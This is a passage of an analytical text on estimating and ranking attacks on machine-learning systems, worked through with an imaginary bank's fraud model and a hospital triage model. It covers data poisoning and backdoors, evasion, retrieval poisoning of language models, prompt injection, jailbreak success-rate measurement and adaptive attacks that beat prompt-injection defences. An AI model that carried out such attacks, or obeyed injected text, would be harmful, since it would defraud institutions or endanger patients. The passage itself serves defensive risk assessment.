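Once the bank has found the routes into its decision system, it has to choose which to block first, but published rankings of attacks conflict. In 2019, Marshall and colleagues called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning. Two years later, the eight experts Bitton and colleagues consulted ranked poisoning well below evasion and model extraction.

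### Two assumptions about access

Marshall and colleagues were considering developers who train on unvetted public data, which anyone who can edit a web page can change. The eight experts assumed that write access to the training set is hard to get. They also gave more weight to what an attacker must have and know than to the damage an attack does, so the need for write access lowered the score a lot.

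Neither picture fits the imaginary bank, whose customers can add to its payment history but not edit it. The two rankings also don't measure how often poisoning happens. Marshall and colleagues themselves rate the severity of both targeted poisoning and targeted evasion as critical, and give a lower rating to poisoning that only spoils the data.

Newer work doesn't settle how the attacks rank by likelihood. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, labels poisoning "high-impact, low-frequency" but gives no measured frequency. Poisoning is not among his three most common categories, which cover all but 9 of his 133 reported incidents. Public reports would also miss any poisoning that nobody noticed.

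Other results weaken the assumption that write access is hard to get. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an attack on language models that look up documents before they answer. The attacker planted five documents for each targeted question and succeeded more than 90% of the time, without needing to alter the training set.

Microsoft's *ai recommendation poisoning* (2026) reports more than 50 prompts, from 31 companies, that manipulate the recommendations of AI assistants. Despite the similar name, these attacks work through prompts rather than training data, so they provide little evidence about the risk to the payment model. Microsoft (2025) singles out indirect prompt injection among the AI vulnerabilities reported to it, but those reports reflect what researchers look for as well as what attackers do. Microsoft's severity guide for AI systems ranks flaws by their impact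 on security and considers how easy they are to exploit, but it doesn't estimate how often anyone will exploit them.

The bank therefore has to make its own assumption about access. Its attack tree assumes the ring has a 0.3 probability of getting false labels into the feedback data. If investigators approve almost every fraud report, 0.9 might be more realistic. The probability of successful poisoning would then be 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 instead of 0.06, close to the 0.20 for evasion.

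### What an attack success rate measures

For attacks on models, the number an analyst is most likely to find is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeeded in a test. Copying this rate straight into a leaf of the attack tree is risky. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such rates often can't even support a comparison between two systems. A rate estimates a meaningful probability only once someone has specified what the attacker wants, what counts as success and what the attacker may do.

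Their examples are jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a language model to comply with requests it should refuse. One published comparison reported success rates of 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one, but the new method was tried 392 times on each request and the older one only once. An attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent one model the requests without any jailbreak, up to 50 times each, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, though the two tests did not use an identical judge.

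The bank can't apply this arithmetic directly to its payment model, because the model gives an identical payment the same score every time. A thief has to change the payment between attempts, and similar versions will often fail for the same reason. The chance of 0.67 calculated earlier assumes five independent attempts, so it may be too high unless the thief learns from each refusal.

The result also depends on how much the attacker is allowed to change. Camacho and colleagues based their 13% failure rate for a classifier of handwritten digits on an attack of fixed strength, and a stronger attack would probably have produced a higher rate. A test would overstate the danger to a bank if it let a thief alter every number the bank's model reads, when a real thief can change little more than a payment's amount and timing.

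An attack's measured success rate also depends on which targets are tested. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, object to averaging results over randomly selected targets, because some are much easier to poison than others. Suppose a poisoning attack succeeds 80% of the time against a quarter of the bank's payments and never against the rest. Its average success rate is 20%, but a ring that can identify the vulnerable quarter and targets only those payments will succeed 80% of the time.

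Finally, someone or something has to judge whether each attempt succeeded. If the true success rate is *α*, and the judge counts a share *t* of the successes and a share *f* of the failures as successes, the expected measured rate is *tα* + *f*(1 − *α*). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rate is 0.46 on the first system (*t* = 0.76, *f* = 0.16) and 0.60 on the second (*t* = 0.90, *f* = 0.30), because the judge misses more successes on the first and wrongly counts more failures on the second. The bank would make a similar error if it counted every altered payment that scored below 0.9 as a success, including those that no longer sent money to the thief.

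### Attackers who adapt, and attackers who never try

A defence tested on a fixed list of attacks usually looks better than it is. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that an attacker who knows the defence will probably adapt the attack to get round it. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average on one language model, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. On a second model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some of the defences that had looked strongest against fixed attacks.

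This affects the most useful calculation in the payment tree, which shows what a control would achieve. The bank gives a likelihood of 0.1 that an attacker learns how the model reacts despite the limit on test payments. That figure should come from testers who know about the limit and are trying to beat it.

Even a perfect test doesn't show whether anyone will attack. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that most research attacks rely on mathematical calculations that real attackers may never use, since ordinary intrusion can achieve the same ends. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) separate the frequency of attacks from their chance of success. They calculate risk by multiplying how often someone starts an attack, the probability that it succeeds, and the harm it does.

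Suppose 20 gangs each try to evade the bank's model 50 times a year, succeed with probability 0.2 and take €250 per success. The bank loses 20 × 50 × 0.2 × €250 = €50,000 a year. With 5 gangs it would lose €12,500, and with 80 gangs €200,000. A test of the model would give the same success rate in all three cases.

### Ranges in the payment tree

Given these difficulties, the bank might be willing to say only that the chance of learning how the model reacts, originally estimated at 0.5, is between 0.2 and 0.8, and that the chance of crafting a payment that passes, originally estimated at 0.4, is between 0.2 and 0.6.

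The probability that evasion succeeds then ranges from 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. With poisoning at 0.06 and replacement at 0.02, the probability that at least one route works ranges from 1 − 0.96 × 0.94 × 0.98 = 0.12 to 1 − 0.52 × 0.94 × 0.98 = 0.52. Evasion is eight times as likely to succeed as poisoning at the top of its range, but poisoning is the most likely route when evasion is at the bottom of its range.

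The single figure of 0.263 did not show this. It also did not show that the bank had treated the likelihoods for the poisoning and replacement leaves as exact, though the bank has no better evidence for them.

### Scores and matrices

One way to avoid false precision is to score attacks instead of estimating their probabilities. DREAD, the scheme that Mauri and Damiani used for the solar farms, averages five scores. Rana, Gupta and Gupta (2024), in *A comprehensive framework for quantitative risk assessment of organizational networks*, call it simple and easy to use, but say it ignores features of the surroundings that affect likelihood. None of the five scores measures whether anyone has a reason to attack.

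Averaging also lets high damage make up for a negligible chance of attack. An attack that would ruin every customer but is almost impossible to find, carry out or repeat would score 10 for damage and for affected users and 1 on the other three criteria, an average of 4.6. That is higher than the 4.4 that Mauri and Damiani gave to tampering with the solar farms' data stream, which is far more feasible. Multiplying likelihood by harm would rank the near-impossible attack lower.

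Many organisations instead use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood bands on one side and impact bands on the other. Huwyler says such matrices give arbitrary and inconsistent results. For example, suppose the bank rates a yearly likelihood below 10% as low and one from 10% to 50% as medium, and rates any loss between €100,000 and €1 million as medium impact.

| Attack | Yearly likelihood | Loss | Position in the matrix | Expected yearly loss |
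|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | €110,000 | Medium, medium | €12,100 |
| B | 49% | €990,000 | Medium, medium | €485,100 |
| C | 9% | €990,000 | Low, medium | €89,100 |

The matrix puts A and B in the same cell although B costs 40 times as much, and ranks C below A although C costs seven times as much as A. It also doesn't remove the uncertainty, since a likelihood that might be anywhere between 4% and 48% could fall in more than one band.

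### Ranges and simulation

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) combines how often a loss occurs with how large it is likely to be. Rana and colleagues apply it to attack trees for company networks. Analysts can enter ranges and simulate the result, as they did with ThreatFinderAI for the law firm. Murray and colleagues do this with a most likely value and a confidence interval for every parameter.

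Such a simulation estimates how likely the bank's priorities are to reverse. If every value in the two evasion ranges is equally likely and the leaves vary independently, the probability of evasion falls below poisoning's 0.06 in only about 2% of draws. But if poisoning succeeds with probability 0.18 because investigators approve almost every report, the probability of evasion falls below that in about 49%. This assumption about access therefore affects the ranking more than the width of the evasion ranges does.

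A range also needs evidence. Huwyler notes that the standard databases of software flaws don't record how often algorithms fail through bias or invented answers, so these frequencies are hard to estimate. Without such records, an analyst has to choose the ends of the range and the shape of the distribution between them, a choice that made a large difference to the law firm's estimate.

### How many judgements can experts make?

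Where there are no records, analysts ask specialists. In expert elicitation, a formal way of doing this, several people estimate the same quantities, usually with ranges and reasons, and the organisers combine the answers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used it to estimate how much AI helps criminals attack ordinary companies. Attacks on learned models are a different subject, but getting estimates from experts involves much the same difficulties.

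They considered using attack trees but decided against it because a tree for one network would not represent others, data on particular networks is sparse, and a full tree would need so many judgements that collecting them "may be impossible". The number grows quickly because steps depend on one another. The experts would have to supply 2⁶ − 1 = 63 probabilities to describe every possible dependence among the payment tree's six leaves, and more than a million for 20 leaves. The bank avoids this by assuming that most leaves are independent, but this is itself a judgement, and shared data can make it wrong.

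Murray and colleagues instead asked about each broad stage of an attack, using the tactics in ATT&CK. This lost detail, since one answer had to cover every use of a tactic. It was still a lot of work. For a single ransomware scenario, each expert had to estimate ten risk factors at five levels of AI ability, give a range and an explanation for each of the 50 estimates, and then do a second round after a discussion. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine took part.

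The nine disagreed more about quantities such as the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about probabilities of success, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 1. This is unfortunate for the bank, because tests can help it estimate the probabilities but not the number of gangs.

The experts' ranges were not always a good guide to their errors either. An expert whose best guess is far from the others' should usually give a wider range, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert, apparently overlooking the starting value, estimated that a risk factor would be three times lower with AI than without it. Touzet and colleagues warn that experts may also overrate whatever has recently been in the news, as they might with poisoning after a widely reported result.

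Language models could answer far more questions, and the project tried them. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Human estimates of total risk could be more than ten times as high as the models'. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), workshop participants had doubts about replacing experts with language models, because the idea is new and lacks empirical support. They still wanted to test it, since few people know both AI and the relevant kind of risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at present.

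### What the attacker would choose

The number of attempts depends partly on what attackers stand to gain, so some analysts model the attacker's decision. In the simplest model, a thief picks the route with the highest expected profit. Suppose evasion would bring in €40,000 before the bank noticed, and a working backdoor €250,000. With the costs in the payment tree, the expected profit is 0.20 × €40,000 − €5,000 = €3,000 for evasion and 0.06 × €250,000 − €8,000 = €7,000 for poisoning. The thief chooses poisoning, although it is less likely to succeed.

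The model can also predict how the thief would respond to a control. If the bank reviewed fraud reports more carefully and cut poisoning's chance of success to 0.012, the thief would expect to lose €5,000 on it and would switch to evasion. An attack tree with fixed probabilities can't show that a control against one attack has made another more common.

But the prediction is sensitive to the thief's expected payoff. If the backdoor would bring in €180,000 instead of €250,000, poisoning would be worth €2,800 and the thief would choose evasion from the start. The bank can't know the payoff that precisely, and the thief may not know it either. Camacho and colleagues draw the attacker's preferences at random, which avoids relying on one guess, but the result still depends on the range the analyst allows.

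### When rough numbers are good enough

Defenders of calculation reply that the bank can choose between controls without knowing the true probability of an attack. It needs to know which control reduces the risk most, and sometimes that is the same control throughout the range. The table gives the probability that at least one route works when both evasion leaves are at the bottom of their ranges, and when both are at the top. The limit on test payments reduces the thief's chance of learning how the model reacts by 80%, and the review of reports reduces the chance of getting false labels in by the same proportion. The tighter release check cuts the probability of replacement from 0.02 to 0.005.

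| Control | Evasion at its lowest | Evasion at its highest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.116 | 0.521 |
| Limit on test payments | 0.086 | 0.167 |
| Review of every fraud report | 0.070 | 0.497 |
| Tighter release check | 0.102 | 0.514 |

The limit on test payments works better than the tighter release check at both ends of the range, so if they cost the same, the bank can choose the limit without refining its estimates of evasion. Choosing between the limit and the review does require refined estimates, because the review is better at one end and worse at the other. The bank can use these comparisons to decide which leaves are worth paying testers to measure.

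Omitting an attack from the tree distorts such a ranking less than it distorts the total. Suppose the tree should have included telephone fraud with probability 0.3. If that branch is independent of the others and none of the three controls affects it, adding it reduces each control's benefit by 30% and leaves their order unchanged. The bank would still overlook any control against telephone fraud, and such a control might be better than all three.

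The ranking holds only if the analyst judges every control by the same kind of test. The bank can't compare a limit that its testers tried to defeat with a review that it tested on a fixed list of false reports. If two controls rely on the same data, the bank must also draw that data as a shared leaf in the attack tree, or it may pay for two controls that fail together.

Murray and colleagues add that numbers make mistakes easier to find. A forecast that AI will "significantly" increase losses is hard to prove wrong, but if the forecast is a tenfold increase and losses stay level, the model clearly needs correcting. They acknowledge that there is little data so far on harm that can be linked directly to AI, which limits how often anyone can make this check.

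### Records that would test the estimates

The bank could start by recording failed attempts as well as successful ones, with the type of attack, the model version and the number of tries. It can't calculate a success rate without the failures. The random checks of approved payments suggested earlier would help reveal successful evasions, and the bank could extend them to accepted fraud reports, since a successful false report looks like a true one.

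The bank could then update its estimates by Bayesian methods, which combine an earlier belief with new evidence. Touzet and colleagues consider these methods the natural framework for AI risk. Suppose the bank estimates that an attempt to craft a payment that passes has a 0.4 probability of success, and gives this estimate the same weight as ten trials with four successes. Its testers then make 30 attempts and succeed 6 times. The new estimate is (4 + 6) ÷ (10 + 30) = 0.25. After the next retraining, the bank would have to give these trials less weight, because they tested an older model.

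The bank should test its ranges by writing them down before each month's results and counting how often the results fall inside. If it claims 80% confidence but only half of the results fall inside, the ranges are too narrow.

A bank can check its likelihood estimates for common attacks against its own records, but checking those for rare attacks takes records from more than one bank. If a corrupted training run happens once in ten years, a bank has a 59% chance of seeing none in five years, so seeing none would be only weak evidence against the estimate. If 50 similar banks pooled their records, the chance of seeing none in a single year would be about 0.5%, provided the banks would notice a corrupted run when it happened.

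## What attacks have occurred, and do analysts find them?

The bank can check its likelihoods only against recorded attacks. Public records of attacks on learned models mix crimes with researchers' experiments, and some entries involve no attack on a model.

### What the public records contain

Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, collected 89 scenarios that they describe as real-world attacks. They took 15 from MITRE's ATLAS, 60 from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of incident reports) and 14 from research papers.

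The 60 are the reports from 2018 to 2022 that came up in a search of the database for the word "attack". Reading them showed that only 13 described tactics listed in ATLAS or ATT&CK. Some of the 13 were about the same event, which left eight separate events.

Even the eight are a mixed group. In one, a $35 million bank theft, fraudsters used a learned model to clone a company director's voice and deceive people, but they didn't attack a model. Another is the $50 million theft from the DAO, an investment fund run by blockchain software. Tidjon and Khomh name no learned model in that case. Two more concern research on Tesla's Autopilot. The closest match to a thief evading the bank's model is a report of poachers who got past a wildlife park's security system and killed four rhinos.

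The 15 ATLAS cases, these 8 and the 14 papers make 37 scenarios that Tidjon and Khomh could match to tactics. The most common tactic, with 30 uses, was preparing an attack on a model, for example by training a stand-in or crafting a misleading input. It appears in all 14 papers, as expected, since researchers write such papers to describe these attacks, so the count is a poor guide to how criminals work.

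ATLAS also mixes real incidents with exercises. Its 15 cases at the time included Tay, the chatbot that picked up racist material from Twitter users, and an exercise in which Microsoft's own staff attacked a service on its Azure platform. The staff read what Microsoft had published about its models, entered the internal network with valid accounts, and found the model file and training data. They used these to craft misleading inputs, which they submitted to the live service. The exercise shows that an ordinary break-in can make evasion easier, but not that any criminal has combined the two.

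*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews ATLAS cases and other supposedly real-world attacks and gives reasons to discount some of them as evidence of risk. Academics carried out some of the attacks without malice, and it isn't clear who else would want to carry them out. Others would not have given a real attacker anything useful.

Analysts can now use the maturity levels in ATLAS to set aside techniques that have only worked in research, but the levels don't show how often attackers use the remaining techniques.

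### What practitioners have seen

Surveys can find attacks that were never recorded in a database. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems, and 24 (17.3%) said yes.

| What they described | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
| Other security incidents, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
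| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Only five respondents, or 3.6% of the sample, described attacks on learned models. Two of the evasion reports concerned image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Excluding these two lowers the share to 2.2%. Adding all nine unclear replies to the original five raises it to 10.1%. Roughly seven respondents, about 5% of the sample, worked in finance and insurance, which is too few to estimate a rate for banks.

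The most detailed report of poisoning came from a company that relied on a partner's employees to label its training data. The employees felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work. Investigators at the imaginary bank could have the same motive, but the bank's analysts had considered only bribery. A control that checks investigators' accounts for unexplained money would not catch someone who mislabels payments to protect their job.

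To learn how many systems outsiders could attack, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues later asked 271 practitioners what third parties could read, change or submit. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) compares their answers with the access that research papers assume.

| Attack | Share of respondents whose systems give outsiders the necessary access |
|---|---|
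| Backdoor poisoning, through the training data and later inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion with access to the model itself | 4.1% |
| Evasion without access to the model | 34.6% |
| Model extraction by sending queries | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | 37.3% |

These figures measure opportunities for attack, not attacks that occurred. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the small number of vulnerable systems may help explain why researchers have found few incidents.

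According to a study that surveyed 271 practitioners, research papers often assume that attackers have more access than they do in practice. Of 16 papers on poisoning, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, but few of the practitioners took that much of their data from public sources. This difference matters less if an attacker needs only a fixed number of false records however large the dataset, as Souly and colleagues found for language models. For evasion without access to the model, the papers most often required between 100 and 1,000 queries. In practice, query access tended towards the extremes: 36.5% of respondents' systems allowed no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and a similar share set no limit.

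The low figure for poisoning depends on what practitioners count as access to the data. The bank's model team might truthfully answer that no outsider can open the payment history, but forget that every customer adds to it. In the 2022 survey, the most common reason for calling poisoning irrelevant was that outsiders couldn't reach the data. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that their 2023 results cover only the channels practitioners know about, and that the real threat may be greater. Nearly half the respondents also adapted models that someone else had trained, which would let an attacker poison the model before it reached them.

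### Attackers who don't compute gradients

Many research attacks use gradients, which measure how much a small change to each input would move the model's score. An attacker who knows the gradient can change the inputs that affect the score most. To calculate it, the attacker needs the parameters of the model or of a good substitute.

Apruzzese and colleagues, who work in industry and universities, summed up their objection to this research as "Real attackers don't compute gradients". According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify any real attacker who had used gradients to craft an attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the argument for network intrusion detectors. Outsiders can't see such a detector's gradients and aren't meant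 to query it. The paper argues that simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical, and that most defences against gradient attacks take too many resources for the little they achieve.

The argument is good evidence about technique but weaker evidence about evasion as a whole. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes to a file, measure the effect and keep the best version. A bank thief can do something similar by lowering the amount until a payment passes. Every payment a bank customer sends is also a query to the model, an advantage that the intrusion paper rules out.

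The bank would also find it hard to tell whether a thief had used gradients, because its logs record the payment but not the calculation that produced it. The analysts should therefore keep evasion in the attack tree and assign it the cost of the cheapest method likely to work, which may be trial and error. A control such as the limit on test payments makes sense against this method, but an expensive defence designed only for gradients might not.

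### Which attacks go unrecorded

An attack enters the public record only if someone notices it, recognises that a learned model was the target, and agrees to publish. Each step excludes some types of attack more than others. One person declined to take part in the 2022 survey because of confidentiality. Another person described malware that distorted a model's training and made it perform worse, but blamed a badly configured filter rather than an attacker. A less careful team might have recorded the incident as a poisoning attack or missed it entirely.

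Suppose criminals carry out 100 successful evasions and 20 successful poisonings at a group of banks each year. Victims complain about the missing money, so the banks recognise half the evasions. They recognise only one poisoning in 20, because the final theft looks like any other fraud that the model missed. If they publish a tenth of the cases they recognise, ten years of records will contain about 50 evasions and 1 poisoning. Evasion will look 50 times as common as poisoning, although it is only five times as common.

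Researchers distort the record in the opposite direction. They know what they did to the model and have good reason to publish, so they fully describe even attacks that no criminal would attempt. Adding their experiments to the reported crimes doesn't cancel the two errors, because nobody knows how large either one is. Analysts can use the records to add routes to the bank's attack tree, but not to estimate the probabilities.

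### What studies of STRIDE found

A method can also fail to reveal an attack that somebody has already described. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier studies of how well analysts use STRIDE on ordinary software.

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) concluded that STRIDE, though lightweight, takes a relatively long time to apply, and that analysts who use it tend to overlook threats. Their descriptive study covered only STRIDE, so it doesn't show whether the same analysts would have overlooked fewer threats with another technique.

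Mbaka and colleagues (2025) studied what helps people check whether a STRIDE analysis is complete, and found that written descriptions of the system and the threats were sometimes more useful than the data-flow diagram. The bank's diagram, for example, shows customers' reports flowing towards the label table, but not the rule that payments nobody reports count as legitimate. The criminal ring's backdoor depends on that rule, which a reviewer would learn of only from a written description or from the model team.

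Despite both findings, the diagram is still useful because it shows where data crosses a trust boundary. But supporters of ordinary threat modelling can't assume that an analyst with a complete diagram will list every threat.

### Three methods on one business system

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared three methods made for AI systems. They searched the literature in June 2025, narrowed 337 papers to 8, and looked for methods that suited generative AI and had already been through a case study. Only two methods met both conditions, so they relaxed the case study requirement to add a third.

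- The AI-as-a-Service framework groups assets into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats for each group.
- ADMIn starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI, the tool described earlier, looks up threats to the assets in a diagram.

A small company provided the system, which reads customers' emails and attachments and produces market reports. The system's diagram had 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties. The paper counts three components that use language models, but analyses four processes and the data entering and leaving them. These processes read PDF attachments, handle validated emails, prepare customer records and write the reports.

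The researchers applied each method and matched the threats to the OWASP Top 10 for language model applications. The table leaves out one category, weaknesses in how a system stores and searches text as numbers, because it didn't apply.

| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Found | Found | Found |
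| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Unbounded consumption of computing power | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Improper handling of outputs | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Leakage of the system's instructions | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The AI-as-a-Service framework therefore covered three of the nine categories, and the other two methods covered four. Missing prompt injection is a serious failure when the system being analysed reads emails from outsiders. At the bank, an analyst using the AI-as-a-Service framework on the investigators' assistant might overlook the fraudster's message in the payment reference.

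The gaps that all three methods share may be more important. One is excessive agency, which means that a language model has more permissions or independence than its task requires. If the bank let the assistant close cases by itself, all three methods might lead an analyst to look for false information, but none would clearly prompt the analyst to ask whether the assistant needed that permission. The supply-chain gap is also surprising, because the company bought its language models from an outside provider.

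Seven members of the company's development team then rated each method on a six-point scale on seven criteria, including effectiveness, effort and whether it revealed threats they would otherwise have missed. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven. All three methods scored lowest on threats that involve people as well as technology. Respondents valued the warnings about prompt injection, poisoning and leaks, and one said of leaks through cloud services that "we wouldn't have caught that on our own". To adopt a method, they wanted templates, brief training and a connection to their task-tracking software.

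The ratings are weak evidence of how the methods would work in practice. The seven raters read a report on the results and did not apply the methods themselves, so they scored the effort they expected the methods to take. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues call the ratings initial perceptions. They also note that they studied only one system and had to use judgement when matching threats to categories.

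In the coverage results, a category counts as covered if a method finds one threat in it, however many others the method misses, and the table doesn't show how many proposed threats were false. ThreatFinderAI uses an OWASP catalogue, which may have helped it in a comparison against an OWASP list. Nobody applied plain STRIDE to the same system, so the study can't show whether the new methods improve on it.

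### Threat modelling by language models

Language models could make threat modelling cheaper, but a longer list of threats is useful only if the extra entries are real. Precision is the share of a method's answers that are correct, so false alarms lower it. Recall is the share of the correct answers that the method finds, so it drops when the method misses some.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *ThreatModeling-LLM*, trained a language model to analyse banking systems. They wrote 50 simulated designs for systems such as a cash machine and an account-opening service, and used Microsoft's threat-modelling tool to list the threats to each. A language model proposed countermeasures, which security and banking experts checked. A language model also matched the countermeasures to codes in NIST's catalogue of security controls, and experts checked the quality.

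The training set had 40 designs and the test set had 10. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, performed best when its instructions were improved and it was trained on the examples.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Precision for control codes | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Recall for control codes | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Similarity of the text to the reference answers | 0.944 | 0.979 |

Suppose a design should have 20 control codes. At the earlier rates, the model would list about 15 codes, 7 of them correct, and miss 13. After training, it would list 20, about 15 of them correct, and miss 5. Omissions and false alarms therefore both fell in this test.

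These measures apply to the control codes, not the threats. Wu and colleagues scored the threat text by its similarity to the reference answers, which doesn't count the threats the model missed or invented. The untrained model scored 0.944 on similarity while missing almost two thirds of the control codes, so a high similarity score is weak evidence of a complete analysis.

The reference answers contain only the threats that Microsoft's tool proposed, so a model would get no credit for finding a real threat outside the tool's rules. The designs were for general banking software, and the test did not measure whether the model would find evasion or poisoning in a payment system that learns from data.

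There is less evidence on other tools. Wu and colleagues say that STRIDEGPT, an earlier language-model tool, gives unstable results and categorises threats inconsistently. The evaluation of ASTRIDE by Bandara and colleagues doesn't report precision or recall. These studies don't yet show whether a language model would reduce the number of threats that a bank's analysts overlook, or how many false ones they would have to discard.

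People also raise false alarms. As a check, the 2022 survey included an invented threat, a pattern in the training data that would delete a model after training. Respondents rated it well below the real attacks, but some expressed high concern about it. A comparison of methods needs both a human group and an automated one, and should count the false threats from each.

### How to compare the methods fairly

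To find out which method works best, researchers could randomly assign analysts to different methods and give every team the same systems, documents and time. One group would use STRIDE with a diagram that includes the data, others would use STRIDE-AI, a generated attack graph, STPA-Sec or a language model, and another would have no prescribed method. Each group should include some teams with a machine learning specialist and some without, because otherwise a good result might reflect the analysts' knowledge rather than their method.

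The researchers would also need a list of real threats that doesn't come from any of the competing methods. A separate team could build attacks on a copy of each system and confirm that they work, then add attacks from incidents that the analysts had not seen. If an analyst reported a threat that was not on the list, specialists who didn't know which method had produced it would judge it. They would accept the threat if someone could demonstrate it, and count it as false if it contradicted the facts about the system.

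Some threats matter far more than others, so counting the threats found would not be enough. Suppose the payment system faces 20 threats that together would cost the bank €1 million a year. Two account for €900,000, and the other 18 account for equal parts of the rest.

| Method | Threats found | Share of threats | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 minor | 75% | 8% |
| B | 2 major and 4 minor | 30% | 92% |

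Method A produces the longer list, but the bank would be much better off with Method B. Expected losses depend on uncertain likelihoods, so the researchers should also report the harm each attack caused in the test system and check whether changing the likelihoods changes the ranking of methods.

Even a careful list will leave some threats out. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many appear in both catches, and researchers could do the same with threats. If one team finds 12 real threats, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about 4 remain. The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that all threats are equally easy to find. If neither team has heard of evasion, the true number will be higher than the estimate, so at least one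 team should include someone who attacks learned models professionally.

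## Medicine

A hospital uses a model to read each new head scan and move any that seem to show bleeding in the brain to the front of the radiologist's queue. An attacker could make the model fail and delay an urgent scan, and so could a new scanner whose images differ from those it was trained on. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that device makers assess security and safety separately, so a company selling such a model in the US has to do both analyses and then combine the results.

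The triage model comes under these rules because it interprets images. In January 2026, the FDA eased its policy on software that advises clinicians, but Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* tells companies to expect device oversight if their software interprets images.

### The rules in force in October 2026

The main document is the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which replaced a version from June 2025. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* that the new version refers to the new quality regulation instead of the old one. The guidance isn't binding, but since March 2023 US law has required manufacturers to submit cybersecurity information for any new device whose software can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack.

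The FDA recommends that makers model threats throughout the design process. The threat model should:

- cover the whole system, including hospital networks, connected devices and update servers;
- identify risks and the measures against them, for use in the risk assessment;
- state its assumptions about the system and the place where people will use it;
- include risks from suppliers, manufacturing, installation, connections to other devices, maintenance and disposal.

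The FDA's guidance gives an example in which device makers should treat a hospital's network as hostile and assume that an attacker controls it and can alter, drop or replay messages. Suppose an analyst building an attack tree gives an intruder a 0.05 chance of controlling the network and a 0.3 chance of then altering a scan so that the triage model misses bleeding. This route succeeds with probability 0.015. Under the FDA's assumption, the chance of controlling the network becomes 1, and the route succeeds with probability 0.3. The maker can no longer rely on the hospital's firewall and has to protect the image itself.

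Makers also submit diagrams with explanatory text. One shows the whole system, another shows the path that software updates take, and others show the uses in which a security failure could affect patients. A fourth kind, the multi-patient harm view, covers attacks that could hurt many patients at once. In the FDA's example, all the bedside monitors on a ward restart together, and there are too few staff to watch every patient. The triage model's maker would have to consider that its own update server could send a corrupted model to every hospital on the same night.

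The law also requires a software bill of materials, a list of the software components in the device. At the imaginary hospital, the list would include the software library that runs the model but not the sources of the training scans. The maker needs a separate record of those sources to trace a poisoned dataset.

The FDA lets device makers choose their threat modelling method, but they should explain the choice. Its guidance refers them to the *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* by MITRE and the Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC), a partnership of regulators and industry. The playbook discusses the process and several techniques, and works through examples of fictional devices. The FDA calls it an educational resource, so a maker can't satisfy a reviewer just by saying it followed the playbook.

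Guidance for AI-enabled devices is less settled, but the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final. A change control plan describes the changes the maker intends to make to the model after the device is on sale, so that the FDA can review them in advance. For the triage model, the plan might cover retraining on scans from new types of scanner. The threat model should then cover the retraining process too, because anyone who can influence those scans can influence the next model.

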